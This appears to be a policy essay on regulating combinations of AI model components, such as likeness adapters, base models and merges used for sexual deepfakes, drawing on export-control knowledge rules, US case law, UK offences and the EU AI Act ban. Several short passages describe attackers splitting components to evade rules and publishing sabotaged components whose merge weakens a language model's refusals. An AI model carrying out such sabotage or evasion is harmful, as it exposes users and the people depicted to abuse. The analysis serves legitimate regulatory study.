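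Splitting a gun kit is a less effective way to avoid regulation because the Act also covers the frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism, when it is sold separately. The Court held that even some unfinished frames count. No AI component is as suitable to regulate on its own. Regulating the likeness adapter would burden the fan with the film posters, and regulating the base model would burden everyone who uses it. Two publishers could therefore each release half of a set and leave users to find the other half. Skilled users would hardly notice the extra step, so a kit rule would mainly hinder beginners who rely on ready-made sets.

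The kit rule would also not cover most language-model cases. A recipe that adds a mathematics skill and accidentally weakens refusals has a harmless purpose, however easy it is to follow. An attacker who wants others to unknowingly merge two sabotaged components can publish them under different names and never present them as a set.

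## Duties that depend on what a supplier knows

A publisher who splits a kit into separate downloads can escape a rule that covers only sets of components, even if the publisher knows exactly what users will build. A rule based on the supplier's knowledge would still apply. US export law has a well-developed rule of this kind, with a broad definition of knowledge and a procedure for handling suspicious orders. Such a rule is difficult to apply to AI because component suppliers seldom know what other components users will add.

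### What counts as knowledge

Under section 772.1 of the export regulations, an exporter knows a fact if it is certain of the fact or aware of a "high probability" that it is true or will become true. Officials can infer this awareness from evidence that the exporter consciously disregarded facts it knew or deliberately avoided learning others. For example, a sales manager who suspects that a customer's pumps are going to a weapons plant and tells the staff not to ask could be found to have known, despite not being certain. According to NYU Compliance and Enforcement, a law school blog, this standard has been in the export rules since 1996 and in US foreign-bribery law, where it matters most for bribes paid through agents, since 1988.

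The regulation gives no percentage for a high probability. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a stricter definition based on what a reasonable person would have known, but the old wording remains in force. That wording treats "reason to know" as another term for knowledge, which makes the phrase narrower than it sounds. By contrast, the Treasury Department's *§ 850.216* (2024), from its rules on American investment abroad, lists reason to know as a separate kind of knowledge, alongside certainty and awareness of a high probability.

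The table applies four standards to someone who sells a likeness adapter to a buyer who then makes sexual images of a colleague.

| Standard | What officials must prove about the seller | When the seller is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The seller knew of the planned use | The buyer explained the plan |
| Export-law knowledge | The seller knew, or was aware of a high probability | The buyer also asked which pornographic base model works best, and the seller chose not to ask why |
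| Reason to know | A reasonable person with the same information would have known | The seller honestly missed signs that a careful seller would have noticed |
| Strict liability | Nothing about the seller's state of mind | The buyer made the images |

Export law also uses strict liability. A company that ships a listed machine without the required licence can owe a civil penalty even if it made an honest mistake about the machine's specifications. Catch-all controls need a knowledge test because they cover ordinary items, and strict liability would make pump sellers liable for whatever their buyers did with the pumps.

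### What a supplier must do about a red flag

A red flag is a fact about a transaction that obliges the supplier to inquire before going ahead. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* sets out the procedure and gives more than two dozen examples, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, or a customer who declines installation that is included in the price.

The exporter first checks the information it has for anything abnormal. If it finds nothing, it can rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to verify it. If it finds a red flag, it must ask about the use, the user or the destination, then reconsider everything it knows. The bakery might explain that it has opened a workshop that engraves cake tins, and show the lease. If the explanation holds up, the sale can proceed. If it does not, the exporter must either drop the sale or give BIS the information, usually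 in a licence application, and wait. An exporter who ships anyway risks a finding that it knew of the violation.

BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind". A company must not tell its sales staff to keep customers from discussing how they plan to use a product, and a policy of avoiding bad news usually makes the penalty worse. One employee's knowledge can count as the company's, so staff need a way to report suspicions to someone senior.

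Several of the examples resemble problems with AI components. In one, a country with two military aircraft orders enough parts to service a hundred. Each part is unremarkable, and the exporter notices the problem only by comparing the order with what the buyer already has. In another, someone requests repairs to a previously sold machine that has since been altered for a more advanced use that would have needed a licence.

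### Learning of a violation later

An exporter may discover the problem after the item has left. General Prohibition Ten, in BIS's *§ 736.2 General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, forward, service or otherwise deal with an item while knowing that a violation connected with it has occurred or is about to occur. A warehouse owner who learns that a crate of pumps left the United States illegally therefore cannot simply keep storing it on the grounds that someone else broke the law.

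This gives the rule a wide reach. The law firm Hughes Hubbard advised in 2025 that companies outside China using certain advanced Chinese chips would have to stop unless they could confirm that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had authorised them. But in October 2024, BIS told banks that they may still provide financial services to a customer subject to its restrictions, though they should give those restrictions heavy weight.

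A similar prohibition would matter for hosting sites, whose operators may know of no problem with an adapter when someone uploads it, then receive a complaint with screenshots a month later. A ban on knowingly storing or supplying the file would apply once they read the complaint, but a duty that applied only at upload would not. General Prohibition Ten itself rarely applies to such files, because the export regulations generally do not cover files that anyone can download.

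### The 2025 statement on chips for AI training

In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) applied the knowledge standard to AI. A supplier may need a licence to provide advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will use them to train AI models for companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement also covers data centres that switch existing chips to this use, and Americans who support the training. BIS can add foreign companies that take part to its list of restricted parties even if they broke no rule.

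The statement covers a chain in which a chip goes to a data centre, the data centre trains a model, and an intelligence service uses the model. The seller deals only with the data centre and may have no way to learn about the intelligence service. Miller & Chevalier read the statement as a way around this difficulty, because it put cloud providers on notice that Chinese customers might be training such models. That could make it easier for BIS to argue later that the providers had known.

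In November 2026 BIS added a rule that is easier to apply. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to companies based in the same group of countries. The supplier does not have to know about any link to weapons or spies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading the chips over several buildings. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence.

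The 2025 statement appears to remain in force, because it rests on older catch-all controls and BIS's summary of the new rule does not mention it. It matters less now because, for large data centres, BIS can rely on where the customer is headquartered and the amount of computing, and a supplier can check both. The new rule also formally removed entry 4E091, the unenforced control on model weights.

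The rule is also relevant to the dispute over whether using a model remotely counts as exporting it. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the rule narrows but does not abandon BIS's earlier position that remote computing is outside its rules. BIS still licenses the supply of chips, but now considers who will use them remotely.

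### Who knows what about a combination

A chip supplier can at least ask the data centre about its customers, but the maker of a free adapter has nobody to ask. The relevant knowledge is divided among people who may never be in contact.

| Person | What they know | When they know it | What they usually don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's developer | What the model does without additions | Before publication | Which adapters people will add |
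| Adapter maker | Whom or what the adapter depicts, and the training pictures | Before upload | Who downloads it and what they add |
| Hosting site's operators | The file, its description, the account and the number of downloads | From upload, with complaints later | What people combine on their own computers |
| Operators of a service that runs models | The components loaded together, the request and the output | At the moment of use | What the customer does with the output |
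| Person who merges | All the components, their strengths and usually the purpose | When merging | How the components interact, until someone tests them |
| End user | The request and the output | At the moment of use | Sometimes, which components the model contains |
| Person in the image | That the image exists | After it circulates, if ever | Who made it and with what |

The law can combine what different employees of a company know. But the Export Law Blog, discussing a case against Amplifier Research, points out that the definition of knowledge does not settle when a company knows something, or whether every employee's knowledge counts. No similar principle combines what a hobbyist in one country knows with what a website's moderator in another country knows. If an adapter's maker knows whose face it reproduces and a stranger knows that the base model is pornographic, neither person's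 knowledge makes the other a knowing supplier.

Popular files raise a further question, which is whether a supplier must know about a particular recipient or only that somebody will misuse the file. Suppose each person who downloads a likeness adapter has a 1% chance of abusing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each downloader independently has a 1% chance of abusing an adapter, the chance that at least one will is 63% for 100 downloads and more than 99.99% for 1,000. The maker can therefore be practically certain that someone will abuse the adapter and still be 99% confident that any particular downloader will not. A rule that requires only certainty that someone will abuse it would cover almost every popular likeness adapter and most photo-editing software, while a rule that requires knowledge about a particular recipient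 would cover almost no anonymous downloads.

### Lawful products that customers misuse

In two civil cases about online services, US courts have required more than general knowledge. In the Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman at an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies had known for years that the group used their sites to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove it. They sued under a law that covers anyone who helps an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance".

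The Court unanimously rejected the claim. *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, explains that general knowledge that terrorists may be using a service open to everyone is not enough for liability. The relatives had not connected the companies' services to this attack, and the companies had treated the group's posts much like anyone else's. But the Court left room for liability where a supplier provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells especially dangerous goods. Its example was a 1943 case about a drug company that kept mailing morphine to a doctor in quantities far beyond any normal practice.

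*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) involved more specific knowledge. Record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices of copyright infringement on its network. They argued that Cox kept repeat infringers as customers for their subscription fees while cutting off people who didn't pay. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to its customers' infringement but ordered a new calculation of damages.

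On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that finding. A provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, as Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains. To prove this, the copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged the infringement or sold a service "tailored to infringement". Continuing to serve known infringers is not enough. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor would have kept other grounds for liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

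If courts applied the same approach to model components, a person who published a likeness adapter with instructions for making nude pictures of its subject would probably count as encouraging the abuse. A service that digitally undresses people in photos could count as tailored to that abuse. A general hosting site would not be liable on either ground, even if its operators ignored a precise complaint about one adapter. The result is the opposite under export law, where a supplier who knows of a forbidden use and ships anyway breaks the rule, whether or not it wanted that use.

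The two decisions don't prevent lawmakers from adopting the export approach. In *Cox* the justices defined a form of liability that the Copyright Act does not spell out, and in *Taamneh* they interpreted one phrase in a terrorism law. Neither case concerned a statute requiring suppliers to investigate specified warning signs. The decisions show that, without such a statute, US courts are unlikely to infer a general duty to police customers.

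### Whether the rule rewards not looking

One objection to duties that depend on a supplier's knowledge is that they discourage suppliers from checking their files. A hosting site that scans its files will find suspicious ones and may then have to act, while a competitor saves money by not scanning. This objection is largely correct if the duty applies only when a supplier has actual knowledge.

The export definition partly solves this problem, because it counts deliberate avoidance as evidence of knowledge. A site that closed its complaints inbox to avoid reading about abuse would be in a worse position than one that read the complaints and made an honest mistake. But BIS's warning concerns information that reaches a company in the normal course of business, and does not oblige the company to gather more. A site that has never built a scanner has not cut off any information, so it could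 fairly say that it saw no red flags.

To close this gap, lawmakers would have to require suppliers to carry out minimum checks. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) already sets a similar requirement for some chips. To obtain certain licences, exporters must have checks on customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. For a hosting site, the minimum could be to review the descriptions, tags and sample images it already displays and to answer complaints. The law could also ensure that voluntary checks beyond this minimum do not increase a site's liability if it acts promptly on what it finds.

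### Whether suppliers would refuse lawful customers

A cautious supplier may refuse anyone who looks slightly risky. Let p be the chance that a customer will misuse a component, L the cost to the supplier if that leads to a penalty, and b the supplier's profit from the sale. A supplier who cares only about money refuses when

p × L > b

If a supplier makes a $5 profit on an adapter and the penalty is $50,000, it refuses any customer with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it. A free adapter earns no profit, so any risk of misuse is a reason to refuse. Charities fear such rules as well as companies. Tomaszewski describes *Taamneh* as some reassurance for aid groups that work where terrorist organisations operate and worry about liability.

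Red flags reduce this problem by making p × L close to zero for ordinary customers. A supplier who sees no red flag may believe the customer, and a supplier who resolves one may go ahead. If the customer still deceives the supplier, the supplier has not knowingly broken the rule. This protection works only if the list of red flags is short and specific. A flag such as "the adapter depicts a real person" would apply even to the film-poster fan's adapter, and suppliers would soon treat the flag as a ban.

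The reply is weaker for free hosting. Even a five-minute inquiry costs more than the site earns from most files, so its operators may delete a flagged adapter without asking anything. A seller who makes adapters to order has a reason to ask, because a good answer allows the sale to go ahead. The knowledge rule therefore suits paid work and services that run models, but it would probably lead free hosting sites to simply remove flagged files. Letting uploaders appeal would limit the damage, at some cost to the site.

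### Possible red flags for model components

The following red flags follow the export procedure. Each depends on something that a particular supplier can already see.

| Red flag | Who sees it | Inquiry | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description recommends pairing a likeness adapter with an explicit base model | Hosting site's operators | Ask the uploader whether the person in question agreed to sexual images | Consent that the site confirms with that person |
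| A buyer orders an adapter of a private individual and won't say what it is for | Adapter maker | Ask about the purpose and contact the individual | That individual's consent |
| A customer loads a likeness adapter with an explicit base model | Operators of a service that runs models | Pause the job and ask for consent | Consent, or a filter that blocks nudity |
| A new account uploads a copy of an adapter that the site removed | Hosting site's operators | Check why the site removed it | A removal that was mistaken or unrelated to abuse |
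| A merged model has an "uncensored" parent but its page advertises the original model's safety | Hosting site's operators | Ask for refusal tests of the merged and original models | Results that support the claim, or a corrected page |
| A maker urges people to merge two adapters that have no evident use separately | Hosting site's operators | Ask what each adapter does and test the merged model | A plausible purpose and an acceptable test |

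Under the export procedure, a supplier who cannot resolve a red flag can ask BIS for a licence. For sexual images, the obvious person to ask is whoever's face the adapter reproduces. Relying on consent would protect adult performers who want to license their own likeness, and no agency would have to judge the picture. In the first row, deleting the recommendation should not be enough, because the operators have already read it and know what the uploader intended.

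Some signs are too weak to count as red flags on their own, such as the name of a compatible base model or sexual terms in an adapter's training captions.

Reviewing flagged files takes far less work than checking everyone who downloads them. If sexual tags are a rough guide, about 24% of Civitai's celebrity models, or some 8,300 files, would need an inquiry. At ten minutes each, one reviewer would need about 35 weeks. If the same share applied to the 2,400 celebrity models that users uploaded in December 2024, they would have added about 96 hours of work. Reviews may take longer when the site has to find and contact the person pictured, but even at an hour per file, three or four reviewers could have handled that month's uploads.

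The language-model flags would catch less. They could catch a misleading description or a clumsy attempt at sabotage, but not a careful attacker who gives each adapter a useful function. An adapter that accidentally damages a base model's refusals would raise no flag until someone tested the two together and reported the result.

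## Bans on making or supplying tools for abuse

A person can make and upload an adapter for an obvious purpose without knowing anything about the people who download it. A tool offence is the crime of making or supplying something for a prohibited use, whether or not anyone has used it yet. Under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, for example, a person who builds a fake bank login page for thieves commits a crime before any thief has used it.

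Under these bans, prosecutors have to prove what a tool is for, but not that anyone used it, made an image with it or was harmed by it. This suits combination harms, where publishers and victims seldom know about each other. However, the case depends heavily on the tool's purpose, which may not be clear from the file.

In 2026 the UK and the EU both adopted rules of this kind for sexual images. The UK offences can apply to a single file, but the EU ban applies to AI systems, so it probably doesn't cover most of the files on a hosting site.

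### Child sexual abuse images: section 72 of the UK Act

Before the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, UK law already made it a crime to create, possess or share child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, but not to have a model tuned to produce them. A government factsheet on the Act describes offenders who retrain ordinary image models on abuse material, or on the likeness of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports such material, found a web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

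Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates two sets of offences for England and Wales. The first covers making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" these images. The second covers possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. "Thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", so a base model, adapter, embedding or merged model can qualify, whatever its size. The maximum sentence is five years.

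Section 72 contains no exemption for AI developers, although the government states that the offence "will not criminalise" them. Their protection comes from the words "for use". A company that publishes a general image model has not made it for abuse just because an offender later misuses it. If an offender retrains the model for abuse, they have adapted it, and the offence then covers anyone who possesses or supplies the retrained version.

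Possessors and suppliers, but not makers or adapters, have a defence if they can prove that they did not know what the thing was and had no "cause to suspect" it. This standard is demanding because a single suspicious detail in a file's description could defeat the defence, whereas export law's test is whether a supplier was aware of a high probability. People who receive a file they never asked for have a separate defence if they do not keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence services and the online safety work of Ofcom, the communications regulator. The government can also authorise organisations to possess these tools for testing.

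Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* did not take effect when the Act became law. The official online text still marked it as "prospective" in late August 2026, and the government does not appear to have brought it into force since.

### Intimate images of adults: section 99

Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has prohibited making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The maximum sentence is three years. Possessing such a tool is not an offence under section 99. A purported intimate image is, roughly, a fake that looks like a photograph or film of a real adult who is nude or engaged in a sexual act. Creating one without consent became an offence in English law on 6 February, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*.

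Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, "having regard to all the circumstances", would consider that the supplier was providing the thing for this use. They do not have to prove what the supplier privately intended. A jury could look at the file's name, its sample images, the supplier's messages to buyers and the forum where the supplier posted it. An uploader who writes "for artistic use only" but posts the file on a forum for sexual deepfakes could therefore still be guilty.

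The two sections also differ in whose purpose matters. Suppose a fan makes an adapter for generating film posters of an actor, and a stranger reposts the unaltered file with advice on producing nude pictures. Section 99 applies to the stranger, who is supplying the file for a prohibited use, but not to the fan. Section 72 bans supplying a thing only if someone made or adapted it for abuse, so it less clearly covers the stranger. Section 99's wording suits shared components better because people can supply the same file for different purposes.

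Consent appears in the defence to the section 99 offence but not in the definition of the offence. To use the defence, the defendant must prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without the depicted person's consent. A company that makes nude images of adult performers at their request therefore seems to commit the offence unless it can prove the defence. It could do so by checking each customer's identity and refusing pictures of anyone else.

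This defence is easier for operators of services to use than for publishers of files. The operator of an image service can block requests and close accounts, whereas the publisher of an adapter loses control of it once someone downloads it. A court might accept that a publisher took all reasonable steps by leaving out sexual training pictures, refusing sexual commissions and forbidding misuse in the licence. But it might instead decide that the publisher should have limited downloads to approved users, in which case nobody who published such a file openly could rely on the defence. The defence would matter only after prosecutors had proved that the file was for making intimate images, so the fan with the film posters should not normally need it.

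Under both sections, a site that hosts a user's file commits no offence if it did not know the file was a prohibited generator when the user uploaded it, and promptly removes it or disables access on finding out. This is an easier standard than other suppliers face under section 72, because cause to suspect is not enough to make a host liable. Neither section requires hosts to look for such files. The protection covers storage, so it may not extend to a site that runs a model for its users.

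### What "facilitating" adds

If the offences covered only things "for creating" images, the maker of an adapter or embedding could argue that their file cannot create anything without a base model. Each supplier in the missing-ingredient route could truthfully say that creating the images also required someone else's file.

The words "facilitating the creation of" remove this defence. A file that supplies only the face can be a prohibited tool if its maker or supplier provides it for that purpose. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the supplier also provided the base model, or that the two files were ever on the same computer. Both sections therefore avoid the main weakness of a kit rule, which is that two publishers can escape it by each releasing half of the set.

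The wording probably also covers instructions for combining components. A workflow file that names an actor's adapter and a pornographic base model is electronic information, and it makes the images easier to produce even though it contains no weights. A written tutorial might count for the same reason. That would cover people who teach others to make deepfakes, but it could also worry journalists and researchers who describe the method in detail. The reasonable-person test should protect most journalists and researchers, since a news article is not normally supplied for making intimate images.

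"Facilitating" is so broad that the offences are limited mainly by the words "for use". A graphics card facilitates deepfakes, and so does almost every image model, but that alone doesn't make either illegal, because a reasonable person would not say that a shop sells graphics cards for this use. A base model that generates nude images of people who don't exist is a harder case. Publishing it is not obviously supplying a tool for making fake images of real people, but a page that recommends celebrity adapters to use with it would change the circumstances.

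### The EU ban on systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). One concerns AI systems that produce realistic material showing "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts" or that person in sexually explicit activity. It applies where the person has not given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The other concerns child sexual abuse material, except where national law permits the activity.

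A provider may not place such a system on the market or put it into service in either of two situations:

- Producing the material is "the intended purpose of the AI system".
- The material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards".

The safeguards must reliably prevent the prohibited material from being made and correct misuse that people observe or report. The recitals, which explain the law's reasoning, give examples such as cleaning training data, training models to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and setting up complaint procedures. A deployer, someone who uses a system professionally, breaks the rule only by using it for the purpose of making the prohibited material.

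Whether this applies to components depends on what counts as an "AI system". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act, which defines a system as "machine-based" and able to infer from its input how to generate outputs. The Act treats a model as something a provider integrates into a system. Under Recital 97 of the original AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. On that reading, a base model or merged model alone is not an AI system, and an adapter or embedding, which cannot run alone, is even less likely to qualify.

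Under the definitions, the new prohibition probably doesn't cover bare model files. It probably does cover a model packaged with a program that lets people enter requests, or a model behind a web page. The prohibition also refers to a system's "training, architecture, capabilities", and the recitals mention open-source releases and refusal training, which suggests that lawmakers were thinking about published weights as well as finished apps. But these references also make sense as descriptions of a system with a model inside it, so the definitions are a firmer guide.

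The Act generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not if they fall under Article 5, so an open licence does not exempt a free undressing app. Someone who shares an app as a pastime may not be "placing it on the market", because that means supplying a system in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the system is free. But "putting into service" has no such condition, so supplying the app directly to a professional user could still break the rule.

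People who make deepfakes at home mostly fall outside the ban too, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The definition of a provider also fits them poorly, because a provider must put the system into service "under its own name or trademark", though a regulator could argue that assembling a system for their own use makes them providers. Their liability in the EU therefore depends mainly on national criminal law.

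The ban could still affect how companies treat combinations. A provider's safeguards must take into account foreseeable misuse, including misuse that results from "interaction with other systems". Suppose a company sells an image program that can draw nudity and has a button for loading adapters. The company must guard against customers who add a real person's face if loading an adapter counts as ordinary use, but it may not have to if loading one counts as a "significant technical modification". Ordinary use is the more convincing reading, because loading an adapter takes seconds and changes none of the program's code. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out that the Commission's guidelines from February 2025 do not cover the new prohibitions, so they don't settle the matter.

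### Four kinds of file under both laws

The table applies section 99 and the EU ban on intimate images to the four kinds of file, and lists two versions of the likeness adapter. Section 72 is simpler to apply, because it covers any of these files if, and only if, someone made or adapted the file for child abuse images.

| File | Section 99 | Supplier's defence under section 99 | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
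| An actor's likeness adapter, with film posters as samples | Probably not covered | Seldom needed | Probably not covered |
| The same adapter, advertised for nude pictures | Covered, because it facilitates them | Very weak, unless the actor agreed | Probably not covered |
| A base model that draws nude people who don't exist | Usually not covered, unless the supplier promotes it for pictures of real people | Possible, if the supplier blocks or restricts such use | Covers an app built on it if images of real people are foreseeable and safeguards are missing |
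| An embedding of the actor, advertised for nude pictures | Covered, like the adapter | Very weak, unless the actor agreed | Probably not covered |
| A merge of the actor's adapter and the adult base model | Probably covered, since it is ready to make the images | Weak, unless the actor agreed | Covers an app or web page that runs it |

Under section 99, a person in England who merges the files may have made a prohibited tool, even if they never share it or produce a picture. The EU ban probably applies to the merged model only when someone builds it into a system. The UK law covers more of the chain, but police have little chance of discovering a merge on a home computer before its owner shares something.

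Neither law applies to merges that weaken a language model's refusals, because both concern sexual material. Lawmakers could write a similar offence for components made to help people build weapons, but it would cover only deliberate sabotage, not accidental damage.

### Objections to the EU ban

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, welcomed the proposed ban on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation. But they warned in April, before the final text existed, that no developer can guarantee that its safeguards will never fail. They wanted the ban to cover only systems without adequate safeguards. They also argued that a third party that builds on an open model and removes its protections should be liable instead of the original provider.

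Lawmakers accepted much of this. A general image system is lawful if its safeguards are reasonable and adequate, and under the recitals, corrective measures should take account of how the provider releases the system, including as open source. Lawmakers did not add a separate rule on third parties who remove safeguards, and the original provider is protected only if removing them requires significant technical modification. If users can switch off a filter by deleting one line of code, the provider may have trouble showing that the filter was adequate. Open-source developers therefore have a reason to build protection into the model's weights, where it is harder to remove.

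AlgorithmWatch's proposal helps less when nobody removes a safeguard. An adult base model may never have had a filter, and an adapter that reproduces an actor's face only adds that face. The natural extension is to hold the person who combines them responsible for the new system, but the EU ban generally does not apply if that person acts privately.

*The AI Omnibus* (2026) is more critical, urging the European Parliament to reject the whole package. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, published it in June with Amnesty International, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and others. The groups accepted that the harms were severe but objected to how lawmakers had added the ban. They argued that a rushed simplification bill was no substitute for public consultation and the annual review of prohibited practices that Article 112 of the AI Act already provided for.

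They objected that the ban's scope could affect lawful material and work, including consensual adult expression, sex work, sexual health information, content moderation and security testing. They also expected companies to filter too much, and thought the focus on identifiable people and body parts distracted from the real issue of consent.

The lawmakers reply in the recitals that the spread of undressing apps is an urgent reason to act and that the ban is "closely tailored". It applies only to realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented. It does not cover invented people, cartoonish bodies, accidental results, or edits that do not increase nudity or change the sexual activity shown. Medical and clothes-fitting apps remain lawful if they show no intimate parts or the person consents, and an exception covers patients who cannot consent in an emergency.

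The final wording answers much of the objection about scope, because consent is central to it and a sex worker can still use AI to make images of herself. It does not answer the concern about excessive filtering. A company that blocks lawful nudity loses some customers, but one whose system could foreseeably produce a prohibited image risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Many companies will find it cheaper to block all nudity. The recitals on urgency explain why lawmakers hurried, but not why they skipped the consultation that EDRi wanted.

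### Enforcement so far

No prosecution under section 99 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The offence was then five months old, and the Home Office had published its guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only on 15 October. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence about whether the offence can work.

IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) identifies anonymity, access to platform data and international borders as obstacles to police investigations of sexual deepfakes. Under a tool offence, police do not have to connect an image to the person who made it, but they still have to identify the person behind the account that uploaded the tool. Section 99 also covers acts abroad by UK nationals and UK companies, but this helps little against a foreign hobbyist with no connection to Britain.

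The campaign group #NotYourPorn, the Centre for Women's Justice and the law firm Leigh Day filed a formal complaint about policing on 7 October. Their *Super-complaint* draws on testimony from more than 100 survivors and data from police forces in England and Wales, and argues that police are failing survivors of image-based abuse. It covers such abuse in general, so it does not show how well the new offence works. But if police struggle to investigate cases with a victim and an image, they may give even less attention to a file that nobody has yet reported as harmful.

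The EU ban had applied for only three days by 5 December, and no authority appears to have imposed a fine under it. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban. The Belgian parliament had not set a date to vote on the necessary law.

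That gap matters less for the largest companies. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the Commission's AI Office generally supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into very large online platforms. The Commission would therefore normally supervise a chatbot such as Grok on X. A small undressing service built on someone else's open model would usually fall to a national authority, so delays in appointing those authorities affect the services most likely to rely on combined components.

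## Controls at the base model, the hosting site and the moment of merging

Police have little chance of noticing a merge on a home computer, but other people can make a harmful merge harder to carry out or easier to detect. The developer of a base model chooses what the model learns, the operators of a hosting site choose which files to carry, and people who merge components can check them first. Some already do these things, often without being legally required to, so there is some evidence of what the measures achieve.

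### Leaving nudity out of the base model

A likeness adapter trained on ordinary photographs is much less useful for sexual deepfakes if the base model never learned to draw nude bodies. Developers can aim for this by filtering sexual images out of the training data. Filtering could also help when the likeness comes from an uploaded photograph, a case that a rule about adapters would not cover.

Filtering could matter even if only a few developers did it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, December 2025, revised January 2026) compares ten popular families of video models with public weights. The researchers searched for each family's name on six Reddit forums, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's files to evade moderation. The table gives each family's share of the sexual results, with its share of the non-sexual results in brackets.

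| Model family | Reddit posts | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 40% (16%) | 62% (41%) | 94% (91%) |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 46% (24%) | 8% (9%) | No data |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 6% (9%) | 16% (24%) | 5% (3%) |
| The other seven | 8% (52%) | 14% (26%) | 1% (6%) |

Two model families account for 86% of the sexual results on Reddit. Wan accounts for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai, but also for 91% of the other videos there, so its share is weaker evidence that it particularly suits sexual use. These are counts of search results, not of abusive videos, and the researchers assume that models popular for sexual content in general are also popular for abuse.

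The best evidence on filtering comes from image models. Stability AI trained the first version of Stable Diffusion on web images that included pornography, then filtered out adult images before training version 2.0, which it released in November 2022. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 sexual models derived from version 1 and 186 derived from version 2.

Most of that gap exists because people built far fewer models of any kind on version 2. Version 1 had 49 sexual models for every 100 non-sexual ones, and version 2 had 20. These ratios imply about 76,000 non-sexual models for version 1 and 930 for version 2. The 199-fold gap is therefore an 81-fold difference in the number of non-sexual models multiplied by a 2.5-fold difference in the ratio of sexual to non-sexual models.

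The filter may explain part of the difference in popularity too. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned version 2 because it could not generate sexual content, though another also complained about how it drew celebrities and imitated artists. This is a problem for developers, because users who dislike a filtered model can keep using an older one, which the developer cannot recall.

### Whether filtering survives an adapter

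An adapter can restore what filtering removed, as the 186 sexual models built on version 2 suggest. Once one person has trained and published an adapter that teaches a model to draw nudity, anyone can load it alongside a likeness adapter. Civitai hosts thousands of adapters that make video models better at sexual content. Filtering therefore raises the number of files a user needs from two to three, which helps much less if a hosting site offers all three.

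Little is known about how much retraining it takes to undo filtering in image and video models. Kamachee and colleagues cite work by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, which reports that filtering gives language models safeguards that resist tampering, but they acknowledge that this effect is not fully understood in image generators. Alibaba reported filtering all of Wan's training data for sexual content, yet Wan still became a leading tool for making it. The company has not explained how strict its filter was, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter was weak or later adapters overcame it.

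Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data should work better than refusal training when people merge language models without intending to weaken their safeguards. Merging in another component can undo part of a model's refusal training, but merging two components that both lack knowledge of weapons is unlikely to produce that knowledge.

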